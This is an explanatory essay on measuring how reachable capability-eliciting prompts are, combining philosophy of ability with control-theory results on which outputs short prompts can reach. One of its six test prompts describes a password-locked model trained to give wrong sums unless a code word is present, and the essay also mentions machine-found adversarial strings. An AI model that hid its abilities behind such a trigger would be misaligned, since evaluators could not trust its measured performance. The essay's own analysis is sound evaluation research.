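# Measuring how reachable a capability-eliciting prompt is

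## Why the existence of a working prompt does not settle what a model can do

A language model is a computer program that takes text from a user, called the prompt, and continues it. How well it performs depends heavily on the prompt's wording. A model may get a sum wrong when a user asks for it plainly and get it right when the same question follows a few solved examples. People who test models therefore spend much effort on elicitation, the search for the wording that gets the best performance.

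An eliciting prompt is an input on which a model succeeds at a task that it fails on other inputs. Finding one does not settle whether the model could do the task all along. Some eliciting prompts are questions that anyone might type, while others are nonsense strings that a search program found after testing a huge number of candidates, or long instructions that only a specialist could write. Reachability is how easily a stated searcher or group of users, with stated means, would find an eliciting prompt. Possible measures include the prompt's length, how improbable its text is, its distance from natural phrasing, the chance that real users would write it, and the amount of searching needed to find it. Whether any of these bears on what a model can do depends on what "can do" means, a question that philosophers have long debated about people.

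### From prompt to output

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model itself is a mathematical function that takes the list of tokens so far and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Another procedure converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the end of the list. These steps repeat with the longer list until the answer is complete.

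Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt gives exactly one output. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt may give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A single success under sampling therefore proves very little. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a program that ignores its input and draws every token with equal chance. This program has some chance of writing anything a real language model has written, yet we would call it capable of almost nothing. Similarly, Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player, a case that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, hits the bull once in a lifetime but has no ability to hit it, because ability requires some reliability. Greedy decoding removes the luck of sampling,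 but a success can still be lucky in other ways.

### Ability as success on trying

The best-known account of ability in people is the conditional analysis, on which someone can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. G. E. Moore gave a version of it in 1912, and a passage in Hume suggests a similar view. The analysis explains why a seated person can stand up and a chained prisoner cannot walk away.

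Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea to models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Their full definition starts from a query, which is the bare problem (such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34), and a prompting strategy, which is any procedure for turning the query into text that the model can process ("What is 23 + 34?"). A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.

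The prompt is one of those background conditions. So are the tokenizer, the sampling method, the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's first message, and the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The model is only the function from tokens to scores. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He does worse in a badly lit room, but nobody thinks he has lost the skill. Likewise, worked examples in the prompt improve a model's results on many tasks, and researchers raised scores on a set of abstract visual puzzles by changing only how the text was split into tokens. Harding and Sharadin hold that performance changes in such cases while the ability stays the same.

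They also admit that the boundary between a model and its circumstances is largely conventional. Under their rule, anything evaluators hold fixed across all tests of a model may as well count as part of the model, so a prompt is a circumstance only as long as people vary it. If a company attached the same long manual to every input and nobody ever tested the model without it, a claim about ability would naturally be about the model and the manual together.

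So far this is close to the view Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do X if there is some setting in which it reliably does X. The clause about trying is meant to exclude flukes and cheats, which that simpler view counts as abilities. They give two example prompts for an addition problem. One tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The other tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, then asks the same question. If the model outputs 57, the answer is correct, but neither success is evidence that it can add. The same problem occurs in real evaluations. Researchers found that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on a test of logical inference to crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when they wrote cases in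 which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test of whether a model is "trying" to do a task, where the word implies nothing about a mind. The output must change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. For addition, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The prompt that dictates 57 fails the first condition, since the model should still answer 57 when the question is about 24. "Repeating a number" therefore predicts its behaviour better than "adding" does. The random-number prompt fails the second condition, and "picking a number at random" is the better description there.

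An evaluator following the protocol runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and measures the success rate among the rest. If the rate is high under any one set of conditions, the model has the ability. The protocol has three acknowledged weaknesses. The more outputs the evaluator discards, the less the remaining ones prove. In a task such as translation, almost any rewording changes the problem, so there may be no harmless alteration to test with. Finally, no behavioural test can distinguish two capacities that always produce the same outputs, so telling them apart may require examining the computation inside the model.

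A prompt can make a model more likely to attempt a task or more likely to succeed when it tries. On this view, worked examples mostly get the model to attempt the right task, while a request to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes attempts rarer but leaves the underlying ability mostly unchanged.

### When the condition is out of reach

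Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm pressed a famous objection to the conditional analysis in the 1960s. Lehrer imagines someone with a pathological aversion to small round red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Offered a bowl of them, he takes none. It may well be true that he would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he cannot choose to, and so he cannot take one. *Free will and the ability to do otherwise* (Kittle, 2015) reconstructs Chisholm's reasoning step by step. The man would take a sweet only by choosing to, and he could not have chosen to, so he could not have taken one, even if the conditional is true. A true conditional therefore does little to show that someone has an ability when they cannot meet its condition.

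One repair, proposed by Christopher Peacocke, is to say that someone has an ability when they would succeed if they tried and the possibility of their trying is a close one, meaning roughly that nobody could safely rely on their not trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities has a counterexample. Suppose an aversion keeps someone from taking a sweet, but the aversion is a passing mood that might lift at any minute. The possibility of their trying is then close, yet they still cannot take the sweet while the mood lasts. A small distance to the condition of trying may therefore show that an ability is easy to acquire or restore without showing that the person has it now.

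Harding and Sharadin consider a hypothetical version of the objection. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. We would want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this sentence has a definite truth value, given how thin their notion of trying is. To answer the objection, they borrow from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016). *Agentive Modals* defines ability this way: a person can do A if there is some practically available action such that, if the person tried that action, they would do A. For a model that only produces text, Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to the degree that the model is likely to perform it, which they measure by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it.

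That treats availability as a matter of degree, which improves on a yes-or-no answer. But the probability only measures how likely the model is to produce a certain sort of text given a particular prompt. It doesn't measure how likely that prompt was to occur.

Lehrer's own 1976 proposal comes closer to that missing piece. He dropped the "if" and used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. As Kittle sets out the final version, a person could have done A if and only if they do A in some possible world that has the same laws of nature as the actual one, differs from it only minimally, and contains no extra advantages for their doing A except admissible ones. An advantage is admissible if it results from something the person does, and if doing that thing required either no extra advantages or only ones they had secured in the same way through their own earlier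 actions.

Suppose a man is chained to a wall. In a world much like ours, the chain is broken and he walks off, but the broken chain is an advantage he did nothing to get, so that world does not show that he could have walked off. Now suppose a woman stays at home when she could have caught her plane. She lacks the advantage of being at the gate, but she could have got there by booking a taxi and riding in it, and each step was open to her. If a mystery chauffeur had bundled her into a car and driven her to the airport, her being there would have been an inadmissible advantage, and a world in which that happens is no evidence of what she could have done.

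An eliciting prompt looks a lot like an advantage in this sense. But the model did nothing to get the prompt, so Lehrer's rule, applied literally to the model, would make the help in any prompt inadmissible. The rule makes better sense when applied to the user, though this turns the question into one about users. She can type a question, add some solved examples, or run a search program overnight, so the help she gets from these steps is admissible. A secret code that an insider passes to her is inadmissible, like the chauffeur.

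One difficulty with Lehrer's account is that he never defines "advantage". Kittle shows how much the account depends on this word with the example of a dead man who was penniless in life and never gave to charity. In some minimally different world, he is alive, rich and generous, and donates $2,000 to his aunt's dog charity. Only the clause about advantages keeps that world from counting as evidence that he can donate. Yet Terence Horgan and John Martin Fischer objected early on that an advantage for doing something seems to be just whatever increases one's ability or opportunity to do it, which makes the analysis circular. Kittle agrees. The same circularity would arise for prompts if someone tried to separate those that merely ask from those that help, since they would first need to know what the model can do unaided. Part of the appeal of measuring prompt length or search effort is that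 one can count tokens and queries without knowing this.

### The safe

Lehrer's analysis is also too permissive. In Kittle's example, Tom is leading a group out of a burning building when he reaches a door with an electronic keypad. He does not know the code, 4353, but he can press those digits in order without any special advantage. So there is an admissible world in which he opens the door by a lucky guess. Lehrer's analysis therefore implies that he could have opened it, although most people would say he could not.

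Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, offers a theory of why such cases invite conflicting judgments. In his example, Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, 448-961-5237, though nothing prevents her from dialling it. Schwarz holds that "Maisy can open the safe" has two readings. She can open it *effectively*, because an intention is available to her, to dial 448-961-5237, that would cause her to open it. She cannot open it *transparently*, because that also requires knowing which intention would work. Similarly, someone who has never learned the digits of π can utter them in the right order but cannot, in the ordinary sense, recite them.

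Whether people hear "can" in its stronger or weaker sense depends on context. Schwarz points out in *Santorio on being neither able nor unable* that if somebody in a hurry asks whether anyone can open the safe, Maisy's honest answer is no, although opening it is in her power. Other claims are normally understood in the weaker sense. "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds" does not mean that he can hit that exact time at will.

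Mandelkern and colleagues also recognise two readings of such sentences, but attribute them to more objective and more subjective descriptions of the agent's situation. Schwarz disagrees. If the readings differed only in the information the speaker takes into account, he argues, then "If the combination is 448-961-5237, Maisy can open the safe" should sound true, but to him it sounds as false as before. He thinks Maisy herself lacks the knowledge, and stating the number in an "if" clause does not give it to her.

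On the weak reading, a model can give an answer if some prompt would make it do so. This condition is easy to meet because short prompts can reach a great many outputs, so some string of tokens will often produce a given answer. Saying that the model can give the answer may then mean only what it means to say that someone can dial a number they don't know, because they are able to press the right digits. On the strong reading, someone must also be in a position to pick out the right string.

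Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still try them all. At five seconds each, trying every four-digit code takes about fourteen hours, which is too slow in an emergency but feasible over a weekend. Trying every ten-digit code would take nearly 1,600 years. It seems odd to say simply that Tom and Maisy both "cannot" open a safe, and a graded measure of how hard the working input is to find would distinguish their situations. The comparison has a limit, because a safe door opens when the combination is right, whereas someone searching for a prompt that makes a model give the correct sum has to know the sum to recognise success.

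### One prompt for every problem

Take the task of adding two positive two-digit numbers. There are 90 such numbers and so 8,100 ordered pairs. Write M(p) for the output that a model gives to prompt p under greedy decoding. Two claims sound alike:

- There is one text t such that, for every pair (a, b), M(t with a and b filled in) = a + b.
- For every pair (a, b), there is some prompt p such that M(p) = a + b.

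In the first claim, t is a uniform prompt, meaning that one prompt works for every instance of the task. The second claim allows a different prompt for each instance. The first claim implies the second, which is much weaker.

A model that can only repeat a number it is told to repeat can still be prompted to give the correct answer to any problem that adds two two-digit numbers. The sums run from 20 to 198, so 179 prompts of the form "output 57" cover all 8,100 problems. But whoever chooses the prompt has to work out the sum first, so the model does none of the adding.

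Kenny gives a parallel example with a pack of cards, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he cannot pick a red card on request, nor a black one (presumably the cards lie face down). For each colour, some card would satisfy the request, but he has no single way of choosing that gets whichever colour the other person names.

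Harding and Sharadin's test allows a prompting strategy to be any function from problems to inputs. One such function takes the pair (a, b), adds the numbers, and writes "Whatever I ask, output" followed by the sum. This function passes the test even though it does the addition itself. When 23 changes to 24, it writes a new prompt and the model's answer changes from 57 to 58, as the first condition requires, and rewording the question doesn't change the answer. Harding and Sharadin catch the cheat in their own discussion only because they change the question while leaving the instruction to output 57 in place. So the test needs a restriction, missing from their definition, that the text around the problem stays fixed while the problem varies, with the numbers copied in and nothing computed from them. Requiring uniformity adds this restriction.

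Uniformity is not enough by itself. The prompt that dictates 57 is uniform, but it gives the right answer only for the 38 pairs that sum to 57, under half of one per cent of the task. A prompt that contains a table of all 8,100 sums is a harder case. It is uniform and could work every time, but the model may only be looking up a line. An evaluator could test this by deleting the line for 23 + 34 and asking for that sum again. For the same reason, a prompt found by searching on a sample of problems should be judged by its success on problems outside the sample.

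### Six test prompts

Six ways of prompting a model to add two-digit numbers show how the measures of reachability behave. The running example is 23 + 34, and decoding is greedy. A prompt works if the model gives the correct sum for nearly all of the 8,100 pairs. The model may differ from case to case, but in each case it fails on the plain question.

1. The plain question: "What is 23 + 34?"
2. The worked examples: "41 + 25 = 66. 18 + 61 = 79. 52 + 37 = 89. 23 + 34 =". The three solved sums stay the same for every problem.
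3. The machine-found string: about ten tokens of letters and punctuation that mean nothing to a reader, followed by the plain question. A program found the string by trying many candidates on sample problems and keeping the one that gave the most correct answers. The same string goes before every problem.
4. The password: a code word, followed by the plain question. The model's developers trained it to add correctly when the input opens with this word and to give wrong sums otherwise.
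5. The prompt containing the answer: "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The writer has to put in a different number whenever the sum changes.
6. The expert manual: several thousand words on place value, column order and carrying, followed by the plain question. It explains the whole method and never mentions the sum of 23 and 34.

The prompt containing the answer is the only one that is not uniform, and it fails the test for trying when its text is held fixed. The worked examples and the password pass if the model's answers change correctly with the numbers and stay correct when the problem is reworded. If Harding and Sharadin are right about training that teaches refusal, the password lock mainly changes whether the model attempts the sum, and the model still has the ability to do it. The machine-found string is less certain to pass because it might stop working if someone writes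 "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34", and the evaluator would then have to discard its outputs.

The manual is the hardest of the six to judge. A model that succeeds with it passes both conditions, but one could argue that it is only following written instructions. When those instructions are for adding, following them gives the same outputs as adding on every problem, so the model's answers with a correct manual can't distinguish the two. Someone could still plant an error in the manual, such as telling the reader to carry two instead of one, and check whether the answers go wrong in the same way. If they did, the model would be getting the method from the manual. It is debatable whether that disqualifies the model, since a child who adds by following the steps in a textbook is adding.

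If the string still works when reworded, Harding and Sharadin's definition counts four models as able to add: one that works only with the examples, one only with the string, one only with the password and one only with the manual. The definition requires only that a model succeed under some set of background conditions. A primary-school teacher could write the examples in a minute, but the password might be a word that nobody outside the company has ever seen.

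## Which outputs short prompts can reach

If short prompts can get almost any answer out of a model, including wrong ones, then finding a prompt that gets the right answer is poor evidence of ability. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs, offers a way to study how many outputs short prompts can reach. Engineers use it for autopilots and cruise control, typically to work out which states a system can reach from its current one and how much effort it takes to steer it there.

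### States, inputs and reachable sets

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a system of this kind. Its state is the whole list of tokens so far, which grows by one token at each step. The control input at each step is either a token from the vocabulary, which the user adds to the list, or a blank, which leaves the model to write the next token. The output is the last r tokens on the list.

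In the experiments, the initial state x₀ is a fixed piece of text, and the searcher puts a prompt u in front of it. An output y is reachable from x₀ if there is some prompt u for which the model, given u followed by x₀, generates y under greedy decoding. Typing y into the input does not count as reaching it. The reachable set of x₀ contains every reachable y.

If x₀ is "23 + 34 =" and the model follows simple instructions, a prompt that dictates the answer can make it output either 57 or 58, so both are in the reachable set.

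A model is output controllable if every possible output is reachable from every initial state. Nobody can check this directly, because there are infinitely many outputs and initial states. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a statistical substitute, k-ε controllability, which applies to a collection of pairs of initial texts and target outputs. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection if, for a randomly chosen pair, the probability that no prompt of k tokens or fewer reaches the target is at most ε. For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97% of the targets, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03. The same model might need a far larger ε on a collection with stranger targets, so k and ε are hard to interpret without knowing the collection.

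### Steering a single token

Bhargava and colleagues published this work in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which much more capable models have since replaced. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The initial texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and each target was a single token. For each pair, a program searched for a prompt that made the target the model's most probable next token. It started with one-token prompts, adjusted them step by step to raise the target's probability, and tried longer ones, up to ten tokens, when those failed.

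The table shows the share of targets that the program reached.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token picked at random from the whole vocabulary | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The top row uses 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b, with initial texts of 8 to 32 tokens. These targets were fairly easy to reach because language models learn to predict the next token in ordinary text, so the model will often have ranked the true next token near the top already.

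The middle row is more informative. Its targets were the 75 tokens that the model itself ranked highest after each of 25 initial texts (10 for Falcon-40b). At most one of the 75 can be the token that really came next, yet the program reached about 87 per cent of them on average, or about 65 different continuations of the same text. Some of these would have been sensible alternatives, but reaching 65 different next words doesn't show which one the model would have chosen by itself.

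For the last row, the team paired initial texts with targets from anywhere in Falcon-7b's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so most of the targets were initially very unlikely. The program reached 286 of the 616 targets. Some of the lowest-ranked targets became the model's most likely output after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets the program reached, initial rank hardly predicted how long a prompt was needed. Initial probability was also a poor predictor, except that targets that were already probable never needed the longest prompts. An output that is very unlikely without a prompt may therefore need only a few prompt tokens to become the most likely one.

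The experiments also suggest that, for the first two kinds of target, each extra prompt token cuts the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this would continue beyond ten tokens or hold for other models.

All these percentages are lower bounds. A working prompt proves that its target is reachable, but when the program fails to find one, a better search might still succeed. So prompts of up to ten tokens could reach at least 46.43 per cent of the random targets, and the true share may be much higher.

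It may not be 100 per cent, however. One possible reason is the softmax bottleneck, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions. A model summarises the text so far in a vector, which is a list of numbers, and scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing this vector with the token's own. The list usually has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. If the vector for token A is the average of the vectors for tokens B and C, A's score is always the average of their scores. It can never be higher than both, so no prompt of any length would make A the model's single most probable next token.

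The experiments give limited evidence about ability. Each target had its own prompt, so the results give no evidence of a uniform prompt, and the program knew the target in advance. The paper also leaves outputs of several tokens, step-by-step reasoning and dialogue to future work. An answer such as 57 may fit in one token, but a proof or a computer program would take hundreds.

### A limit inside one layer

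A search can prove that an output is reachable, but not that it is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a theorem showing that some outputs are unreachable. It concerns self-attention, the operation in which a model combines information from different tokens. Each token enters self-attention as a vector and gets a new vector, a weighted average of contributions from the tokens in the text. Three tables of learned numbers control this process. The query and key matrices determine how much weight one token gives to another, and the value matrix determines what each token contributes.

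Suppose that the text has some fixed tokens and a user puts k tokens in front of them. The user wants a certain fixed token to come out of the layer with a particular target vector. Without the user's tokens, it would come out with some other vector. This other vector has a part that points along the target and a part at right angles to it. Call the length of the right-angled part S. The user's tokens must cancel this part exactly, because the target has nothing in that direction. Whether they can depends on these quantities:

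- M_u and M_x are the greatest lengths that the vectors of the user's tokens and of the fixed tokens can have.
- σ_q, σ_key and σ_v are the largest factors by which the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector (their largest singular values).
- α equals σ_q σ_key M_u M_x divided by the square root of the length of the key vectors. It limits how well a fixed token and a user's token can match, so that no user's token gets a raw weight above eᵅ.
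- g is the total raw weight that the fixed token gives to all the fixed tokens, itself included.

The proof compares the two sides. Let w be the total raw weight of the user's tokens. The layer divides every raw weight by the overall total, g + w, so that the weights add up to one. This shrinks the right-angled part that the user has to cancel to gS/(g + w). The user's tokens contribute a vector no longer than wσ_vM_u/(g + w). The common divisor drops out, so cancelling requires gS to be no greater than wσ_vM_u. Since w is at most k times eᵅ, the target is out of reach whenever

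S > kγ, where γ = eᵅσ_vM_u / g.

The threshold grows in proportion to k because each extra token can add at most eᵅ of raw weight to the user's side. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 3.2 and γ is 0.5. Six tokens can cancel at most 3.0, so no prompt of six tokens or fewer reaches the target. At seven tokens the threshold is 3.5, so the theorem no longer rules out reaching the target. The target may still be unreachable, because the inequality only gives a sufficient condition for failure.

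A large g lowers the threshold and so makes targets harder to reach, as expected when the fixed tokens already give one another a lot of weight. A remark in the paper's appendix incorrectly reverses this relationship. The bound is also loose in most cases. It assumes that each of the user's tokens matches the fixed token as well as the matrices allow, and the exponential eᵅ, which is about 22,000 when α is 10, magnifies any slack.

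The theorem covers only one layer, while a language model stacks many such layers with other operations between them. Bhargava and colleagues describe the extension to several layers as an open problem. The theorem is also about reaching an exact vector, but a user who wants a model to write "57" only needs 57 to score higher than the other tokens, and many vectors would do that.

One operation they leave out makes a big difference. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, and modern models usually combine this with a step that rescales the input to a standard size. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) asked whether a network can produce any possible output vector if given the right input. They found that self-attention alone often cannot, but that it can with the residual connection and the rescaling step.

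A layer that acts on a single vector can produce any output vector y. Call the layer's operation f and the rescaling step LN. To produce y, we need an input x with f(LN(x)) + x = y, or x = y − f(LN(x)). Rescaling keeps LN(x) within a fixed distance of zero, so f(LN(x)) has length at most some number B. The right-hand side therefore always lies within distance B of y. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that maps a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, so some x within distance B of y satisfies the equation.

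Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that this holds for GPT-style models as a whole, for almost all parameter settings. However, the result depends on choosing the input vectors freely, and a person typing a prompt can supply only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that even when an input exists, finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

### More outputs than prompts

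With real prompts, simple counting gives a limit that applies to every model. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The number of prompts with at most k tokens, including the empty one, is

1 + V + V² + … + Vᵏ,

which is less than 2Vᵏ whenever V is at least 2. Under greedy decoding each of these prompts leads to one output, so from a given initial text they reach fewer than 2Vᵏ different outputs. There are Vʳ possible outputs of r tokens. The share that prompts of at most k tokens can reach is therefore less than

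2Vᵏ / Vʳ = 2Vᵏ⁻ʳ.

If V = 65,536 = 2¹⁶ (Falcon's vocabulary size), k = 10 and r = 20, the reachable share is less than 2 × 2⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The model's training and size don't affect this bound. For single-token outputs, the bound is far above 1 and excludes nothing, so it does not conflict with the Falcon and Llama experiments. It starts to matter once the output is longer than the prompt. With ten-token prompts and eleven-token outputs, the reachable share is less than 1 in 32,768.

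The limit needs adjusting for sampling, because a single prompt may then occasionally produce any output. Suppose we count an output as reachable only if some prompt produces it with probability at least θ. The probabilities of a prompt's outputs add up to at most 1, so each prompt can reach at most 1/θ outputs, and the bound becomes 2Vᵏ⁻ʳ/θ. At θ = 0.01, the bound for twenty-token outputs rises a hundredfold, to only about 10⁻⁴⁶.

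In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for a user who may intervene before the model writes each token. If the user has |U| possible inputs at each step, the model can produce at most |U|^τ different outputs in τ steps under greedy decoding, and never more than the number of possible strings of τ tokens. A user with ten possible inputs and three chances to intervene can therefore get at most 1,000 outputs.

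These bounds count every string of tokens, and almost all strings are gibberish. Ten-token prompts may reach a much larger share of the twenty-token texts that make sense, but counting alone can't show whether they do.

### Meaningful sentences and a day's work

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) excludes the gibberish by considering only meaningful sentences, which it defines as those that can be made by cutting up, joining and completing segments of text from the Internet. A meaningful sentence does not have to be true or even sensible, as long as a person could have written and posted it. The paper calls a model well trained if, for some probability θ above zero, every sentence the model produces with probability at least θ is meaningful. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is a starting input from which the model will almost certainly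 produce that sentence within a limited number of steps.

Which strings count as meaningful depends partly on how long a segment has to be. If a single token counted as a segment, people could assemble any string, so every string would be meaningful. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge this and require segments to be longer than one token, but they do not set a length. The definition also counts as meaningful anything that people have already posted, so, read literally, it would include a machine-found string once someone published it.

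They also propose a limit on time. They think that if a user can choose only the first token, the sentences a model can reach with near certainty probably include every meaningful sentence, and they find that case uninteresting. The problem becomes harder, and closer to practice, when the user can write part of a sentence but has only a limited number of steps, such as the number a prompt engineer could take in a working day. The reachable set then shrinks, because an output that takes a month of work to obtain would be unreachable for someone with a day.

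Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained models are controllable within the space of meanings, but they assume as a postulate that, for every meaningful sentence, some meaningful input leads the model to it. They say that an exhaustive search could test this in theory, but that there are too many sentences to do so in practice. The counting limit does not refute the postulate, because the inputs can be as long as the outputs.

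Two theorems address which models a user could control in conversation. The first gives a necessary condition. If a user can bring about any desired ending of a given length, then, with the latest tokens fixed, the user must be able to get every possible next output by varying the earlier ones. The second gives a much stricter, sufficient condition, that changing one token at a certain position, with all the others fixed, yields every possible output exactly once. Real models seem unlikely to meet this second condition. After a long passage about Paris, for instance, swapping a single early word would often leave the next word the same.

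Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful sentences makes the theory hard to apply, since people feed models strange inputs. Soatto and colleagues themselves say that one cannot predict what a well-trained model will reach from gibberish. The restriction also only sorts prompts into two groups, so it treats a string that a program finds in a minute the same as one that takes a year to find, though excluding machine-found strings from the start may seem an advantage for judging ability.

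### How often a chosen kind of prompt succeeds

Prompts are only one kind of control input. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that uses ideas from control theory to steer models by optimising their inputs, editing their parameters or changing their internal signals as they run. Each kind of input gives a different reachable set. Cheng and colleagues (ICLR 2026) designed GenCtrl to handle any of them, though their experiments use prompts.

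Their framework describes a dialogue in which the user and the model take turns after some initial text. A measuring function converts each of the model's replies into a value, such as its length in characters or a formality score between 0 and 1. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce at a given turn. A target is therefore a property that many texts share, whereas Bhargava and colleagues required an exact token. Because a score can take infinitely many values, the tester sets a tolerance, such as 0.1, and divides the range into a finite number of bins, N.

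The tester then decides how to draw inputs at random. In the formality experiment, for example, the inputs were requests for levels of formality spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. A bin's probability is the chance that an input drawn this way leads to a reply in that bin. The p-approximate reachable set contains the bins whose probability is at least p.

The first theorem gives the number of draws needed to find all of these bins. If a bin has a probability of at least p, a single draw misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no greater than δ gives

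m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The theorem also requires m to be at least N, since m draws cannot land in more than m bins.

Suppose the task is adding two-digit numbers, the two outcomes are a right sum and a wrong one, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Then m must be at least log(0.025)/log(0.99), which is about 367.04, so the tester needs 368 draws. If all 368 prompts lead to wrong sums, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that right sums have a probability below 1 per cent for prompts drawn in the same way. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the model or its size, but lowering p to 0.001 raises it to 3,688.

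To check the theorem, Cheng and colleagues collected 10,000 replies from Google's Gemma3-4B on the formality task and treated them as the true distribution. The formula requires 104 draws in this case. When they repeated the procedure 200 times at various sample sizes, about 40 draws were enough to meet the 95 per cent standard, so the bound is about two and a half times the number needed.

One of the paper's worked examples gives a sample size that is too small. The example tests whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity score between 0 and 0.4, with eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. It gives a sample size of 2,204, but the formula gives 5,073. The error comes from taking a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural one in the denominator. With 2,204 draws, the theorem guarantees only about 12 per cent confidence instead of the intended 95 per cent.

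A second theorem covers different starting texts. An outcome is α-controllable if it is in the p-approximate reachable set of at least a fraction 1 − α of starting texts. To estimate which outcomes qualify, the tester samples starting texts and keeps only the outcomes that occur from every one. With α = 0.1, an outcome reachable from fewer than 90 per cent of starting texts has a chance of at most 0.9⁶¹, or about 1 in 600, of being kept after 61 texts. The number of starting texts must be at least log(εδ′)/log(1 − α), where ε is the amount of wrongly included outcomes that the tester will tolerate and δ′ is the risk of exceeding it. Cheng and colleagues used 61 texts and, for formality, 204 dialogues from each, or 12,444 dialogues per model.

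### What Cheng and colleagues found

In the formality task, the team asked a model to write a story with a given percentage of formality, and a separate program scored the result. If the score was off, the model received an automatic message that said whether the story was too formal or too informal, repeated the target, and asked for another attempt. A dialogue could last up to five turns. The team tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with and without five example texts at different levels of formality. Coverage is the share of the possible outcomes that the model reached from all 61 starting texts.

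Without examples, no model had full coverage after five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. With examples, coverage was 0.57 for SmolLM3-3B and 1.00 for the other two. The examples seem to have helped a lot. When the team asked Qwen3-4B for 25.65 per cent formality, it turned the example labelled 25 per cent, "Wow I'm so tired", into a complaint about the weather, which scored 12.27. After one correction, it wrote a similar complaint that scored 25.24.

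The same models did much worse on other simple tasks. The table shows coverage after five turns, with five examples and greedy decoding.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a given formality | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Odd or even number | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

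SmolLM3-3B had a coverage of 0.00 on odd and even numbers, even though it usually gave the kind of number the team asked for. The estimate keeps only the outcomes that occur from all 61 starting texts, so a failure from a single text removes an outcome. With sampling instead of greedy decoding, all three models had a coverage of 1.00 on this task.

High coverage also doesn't mean that a model does what the user asks. A model that ignored every request and wrote at random levels of formality would have excellent coverage, so the team separately measured how far each reply was from the target. On formality, Qwen3-4B with examples had a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

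The team tested versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples, and coverage on formality rose with model size. Accuracy improved most between the two smallest models and then levelled off. Even the largest model had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random replies. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results may be a poor guide to the strongest models now in use.

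### Unreachable by whom

In GenCtrl, an outcome is unreachable if it is rarer than p under the inputs the tester chose, even if some other prompt would produce it. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could reach the levels of formality they requested, but their method still found that none of the models could reach the whole range without examples. The guarantee applies only to the chosen inputs, starting texts and measuring function, so a tester who changes any of them has to draw new samples. The result therefore depends heavily on whose prompts the inputs represent.

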